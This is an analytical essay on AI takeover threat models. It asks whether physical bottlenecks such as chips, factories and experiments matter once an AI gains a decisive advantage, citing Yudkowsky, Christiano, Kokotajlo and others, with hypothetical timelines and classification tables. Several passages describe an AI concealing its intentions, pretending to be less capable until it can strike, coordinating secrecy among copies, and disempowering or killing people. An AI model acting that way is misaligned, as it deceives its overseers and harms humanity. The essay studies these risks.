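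Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage is about control. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that such an advantage depends on how strong everyone else is, since a technology that would have let someone conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI might therefore be able to kill everyone long before it could rule securely.

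An advantage also matters only if its holder uses it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not take over the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that many of the constraints on people in such a position would not apply to an AI. For example, people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and an AI might not be. That is possible, but it is a claim about the AI's preferences rather than its abilities.

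Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, moves the decisive moment earlier. He argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, which could come years before world output speeds up or anyone deploys a superhuman AI. He gives three examples:

- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Other developers will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
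- Weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown.
- AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments and AI projects can't take the risk seriously.

None of these requires an AI to own a factory or design a protein. If humans can lose control in these ways, some difficulties that an AI would meet *before* the physical-capability threshold could be moot too.

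European expansion is a partial precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's sea routes, but world economic growth did not take off until the nineteenth century. Anyone relying on economic figures to detect the shift in power would have noticed it far too late.

Kokotajlo's examples are harder to judge than a physical takeover because they depend on predictions about politics. Opposition to slowing AI down might collapse after a serious accident, in which case a point that looked final would turn out not to be. He also allows that people might lose influence gradually over several years. One critic thinks this gradual loss is the normal case and that any single date only approximates it.

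### Difficulties that come before the threshold

Defenders have sometimes said little about the period before the threshold, where the mootness reply doesn't apply. In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky said that an AI would be either so slow that it was practically stuck or so fast that it exploded. He argued that the range of speeds people would find comfortable is narrow, and that an AI had no particular reason to fall within it.

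A reader, Phil Goetz, answered that the AI does have a reason, because it starts out limited to human speeds. People do all the early work of improving it, possibly for many years, and for some time afterwards it relies on them to build its parts. Goetz was questioning only "the first year or decade". The mootness reply doesn't apply to a decade at the start, which would be long enough for people to pass laws, build defenses or change their minds.

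Defenders can answer that the AI needs only one route that avoids the difficulty. For example, Karnofsky describes on Cold Takes numerous human-level AIs whose plan requires no new science, so they would not have to wait for protein experiments.

AIs taking the route through numbers would have to wait for chips. The 1.7 million copies of DeepSeek v3 that would fit on the world's AI chips could each do many jobs at once, but a population to rival eight billion people would probably need a lot more hardware. A defender therefore has to describe one complete route, and cannot take the route through numbers to avoid the experiments and then switch to the route through proteins to avoid the chip shortage.

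"Slow experiments" is also too broad a category to call moot or not. If an AI needs 30 successive experiments to make its first molecular factory and 300 more to perfect it, the reply shows at most that the 300 are moot.

### A slope instead of a threshold

Physical power may build up so gradually that no single date is clearly *T*. Forethought expects an industrial explosion to change speed as it goes through phases, with nanotechnology arriving only in the third. If a difficulty appears when AI runs a tenth of the world's factories, whether it comes before or after the threshold depends on how much industry someone thinks a takeover requires.

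Yudkowsky answers, in his discussion of takeoff speeds with Christiano, that a smooth rise in ability can still produce a sudden event. An AI that can hide only 95% of what its actions mean from the people who run it does nothing suspicious, because it would get caught. An AI that can hide everything strikes. It might come only two hours after the first, and people would have seen no warning.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the same idea with an AI whose IQ doubles every six months. It has reached 200 and thinks it needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to keep quiet for a year and perhaps pretend to be less capable than it is. Progress would look slow during that year, then very sudden.

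Christiano doubts that AIs could hold back like this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he points out that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which would weed out the ones that don't. He expects people to have seen earlier systems do something slightly less impressive by the time an AI can develop molecular nanotechnology.

His argument is convincing for abilities that companies train and measure, such as scientific research, but less so for abilities that nobody rewards, such as quietly gaining influence over officials. An AI could also do brilliant research openly and hide only what it intended to do with the results.

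But hiding is risky when many AIs have to do it. If ten different AIs each had an independent 90% chance of keeping their plans secret, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten succeeded. An AI that overestimated its ability to hide could act too soon and warn everyone. Copies of the same AI would be less likely to give such a warning, since they might all make the same decision.

### Dependence on people and competition from rivals

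Someone can conquer people while depending on them. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire between 1519 and 1521, with a few hundred Spaniards at first and many thousands of local allies. Defenders can argue that an AI could likewise seize control while people still ran its power stations.

The same story shows how long the outcome can stay open. Cortés had captured the emperor by the end of 1519, but the following summer the city's people drove his forces out with heavy losses. He recovered because his allies stayed with him. An AI that needs human workers is in a similar position until it can replace them. Replacing them is a difficulty that comes after the AI has seized power, but it isn't moot, because the workers could still decide who wins.

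Later difficulties can also affect earlier decisions. In the house-buying example, a buyer who had checked whether the piano would fit through the front door might not have bought the house. Similarly, a careful AI that expects its chips to fail may postpone its takeover. Defenders can reply that the extra time helps people only if they use it. That is fair, but the difficulty changes when the attack comes and might change whether it succeeds.

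Rivals raise a different problem. Hanson's main objection to Bostrom's book was that one project can't overtake the world unless it innovates faster than everyone else combined, and everyone else is already trying hard. Christiano expects the relevant technology to attract trillions of dollars, which would leave few easy breakthroughs for one laboratory to find first. He told Yudkowsky that if a system can explode in a day, then a system built years earlier could have exploded in a month, and would have done so first.

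Yudkowsky answers with the analogy of a nuclear pile, arguing that two projects with almost the same technology could fall on opposite sides of *k* = 1 and have very different results. In a 2019 essay that the EA Forum entry recommends, Kokotajlo also argued that even a soft takeoff can lead to a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival if ability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Faster growth therefore turns an ordinary lead into a huge one, as long as the rival can't steal or copy the leader's work.

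Competition among AIs would not necessarily protect people either. European empires conquered much of the world while fighting one another. Several well-matched AIs might keep any one of them from ruling alone and still leave people with no say. The rivalry would then determine which AI got what, but it would be moot to the question of whether people kept control.

### Arguing in a circle

Suppose a critic says that an AI couldn't keep its chip factories running. A defender replies that this doesn't matter, because the AI has already won. The critic asks how the AI can have won if its factories are failing, and the defender says that a superintelligence would have found a way to run them.

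This defender has switched from an answer about the order of events to one about how good the AI is at running factories. The new answer may well be true, but it needs its own evidence. The order of events no longer matters, because the defender would need the same evidence if the factories came first.

A defender can avoid circular reasoning by explaining why the outcome would be final even if the factories failed, rather than claiming that the AI would be too clever to let them fail. For example, if the AI had already killed everyone with a disease, a factory failure would not bring them back.

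### The same delay can be moot for one question and not for another

People want to know about more than who ends up in control. A delay that doesn't change that can still have a large effect on growth, medicine and how much warning people get.

Delays in building factories and power lines matter a great deal to Christiano's forecast of a four-year doubling in world output, or growth of about 19% a year. They hardly matter to Yudkowsky's forecast, because he said in his discussion with Christiano that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Even proof that robots will take thirty years to transform industry would not refute his forecast.

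Benefits can arrive late even when the AI is on people's side. *My AI Opinions* describes a "diffusion gap" between when AI could do 90% of knowledge jobs and when it actually does half of them. The post gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten, since companies have to train AI for particular uses and get past regulators. A three-year delay in testing a cure would make it too late for a patient with two years to live, however securely people control the AI that designed it. Kelly's argument about aging research is strongest for benefits like these.

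How much warning a bottleneck gives depends on which events it delays. Loosemore and Goertzel compare an AI that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. The slow one might need a rare and expensive supercomputer whose owners are in no hurry, while the fast one might run on ordinary hardware with freely available software. They call this a fairly minor difference in the underlying process, but the slower AI gives governments and companies much more time to adapt. A hardware shortage can therefore be vital to planning for an explosion even if it doesn't affect whether one happens.

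A bottleneck can also deprive people of warning. If people could lose control before new factories appear, slow construction would only keep the world looking normal for longer. Investors would see ordinary growth figures, and governments would conclude that nothing urgent was happening. Kelly may be right that the day after superhuman AI arrives will look much like the day before, but that is reassuring only if people cannot lose control while the world still looks normal.

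### When weaker AIs settle matters first

Skeptics and gradualists can use the mootness reply against its proponents. If weaker AIs settle the outcome before anyone can build a molecular factory, arguments about what a superintelligence could do with one are moot too.

Christiano makes this case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks Yudkowsky's story describes what would happen if someone magically received an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it with the intended goals. He expects that in the real world, other AIs will come first. By the time an AI could decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, those earlier AIs would have either killed people "in more boring ways" or radically advanced human research.

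These two possibilities make nanotechnology irrelevant for different reasons. If weaker AIs have already killed everyone, nothing later can change that. If they have advanced research instead, the outcome may still be open, but the AI with nanotechnology would face a different world, where people might have better vaccines, better computer security and AIs of their own to watch for trouble. Nanotechnology could still be dangerous then, but nobody could judge how dangerous by assuming the defenses of 2026.

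Some people who take nanotechnology seriously agree. In one online argument, a commenter guessed that 10,000 of the smartest scientists, given a billion years to think and essentially no experiments, might have a 40% chance of working out how to build it. An opponent answered that no amount of thinking would tell them how many fingers he was holding up behind his back. The first commenter considered the question fairly unimportant, because weaker AIs would have made humanity obsolete by then.

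Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI might disempower people in an abrupt "coup" with little chance of resistance. He thinks the world could become unrecognizable within years, and possibly months, of AI having a large impact. According to Astral Codex Ten, he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what the world will look like just before the dangerous moment.

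Yudkowsky answers that the earlier AIs may exist without changing much, because a system with 95% of the necessary technology might not have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery, he says, but they can't build a spacecraft that gets a tenth of the way to the Moon. He adds that a year before Bitcoin, nobody was using a forerunner of it for a tenth as many transactions. He grants that a company might earn a lot from a superhuman translator six months before the end, but says this doesn't matter because everyone still dies.

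That is also a mootness argument, but about earlier events. Christiano considers the powerful later AI irrelevant because weaker ones will already have changed the situation, while Yudkowsky considers the weaker ones irrelevant because the later AI will decide everything.

The chimpanzee example is weaker than it looks because, as Christiano points out, evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to use technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential. AI companies do train their systems to be useful, and would probably find such a change as soon as it was available. But usefulness can still arrive suddenly. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, transforms society.

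Events since their 2021 discussion favor Christiano on one point. He predicted that before AI could do all AI research, there would be a stage when people and AI together made progress twice as fast as people alone. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 looks a lot like the start of that stage, though the estimate is uncertain. But world output has not begun to double every four years, so the economic part of his forecast is still untested.

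Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on only one bet, and its result slightly favors Yudkowsky. He thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did that AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. But a contest result is very weak evidence about whether weaker AIs will have already changed the world before the first AI able to take over arrives.

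One commenter understands Yudkowsky to expect an AI's self-improvement to be fastest *after* it has killed nearly everyone. If so, even an intelligence explosion that was bound to fizzle out might do so too late to save anybody. The danger would then depend on how much harm the AI could do with the abilities it had before the explosion.

### One delay in three places

A made-up timeline shows why the timing of a bottleneck matters. Suppose an AI becomes capable of planning a takeover in January 2030. With no serious bottleneck, it needs six months to gain physical power, and people lose control in July 2030. Six months later, new factories and robots make the change obvious to everyone.

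Now add a single three-year delay.

| Where the delay falls | AI is capable | People lose control | Change is obvious | Time to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | January 2030 | July 2030 | January 2031 | 6 months |
| Before the threshold | January 2030 | July 2033 | January 2034 | 3.5 years |
| At the threshold | January 2030 | Between July 2030 and July 2033 | January 2031 | 6 months to 3.5 years |
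| After the threshold | January 2030 | July 2030 | January 2034 | 6 months |

If the delay comes before the threshold, it might consist of experiments that the AI must finish before it can build anything dangerous. People then gain three years, but they can't rely on economic changes for warning, because the obvious ones still come six months after they lose control. They would have to notice what the AI can do, or find the laboratories where it is working.

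At the threshold, the AI seizes power on schedule but needs human workers for three more years, until robots can replace them. The new factories are visible from January 2031, when the workers can still stop working. There may be no exact date on which people lose control. If their chance of regaining it were 80% in July 2030 and halved every year, it would be 40% after one year and 10% after three. Each month of delay would reduce the chance, with the largest reductions in the earliest months.

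If the delay comes after the threshold, the AI is already secure and only its large factories are late. People have the same six months before they lose control as they would with no delay. The world then looks normal for another three and a half years, so an observer who dated the takeover by the new factories would be wrong by that much. Any cures that depend on the factories would also be three years late.

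In all three cases, a critic could correctly say that physical constraints caused a three-year delay, but we can't tell from that alone whether people had longer to act.

### Classifying a bottleneck

More than one of these answers can apply to the same bottleneck, so it is worth asking every question.

| Question | If the answer is yes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Does every workable route to physical power go through it? | It is not moot, and its length matters | Enough chips to run the AI |
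| Could it make the AI lose power it has already gained? | It is not moot until the AI has dealt with it | Human workers in power stations |
| Would a careful AI foresee it and wait? | It can delay a takeover, even though it comes later | Replacing worn-out chips |
| Does it slow only what happens after people lose control? | It is moot for control, but not for growth or benefits | Building the thousandth robot factory |
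| Will weaker AIs have settled who is in control by then? | It is moot for control | Perfecting molecular nanotechnology |
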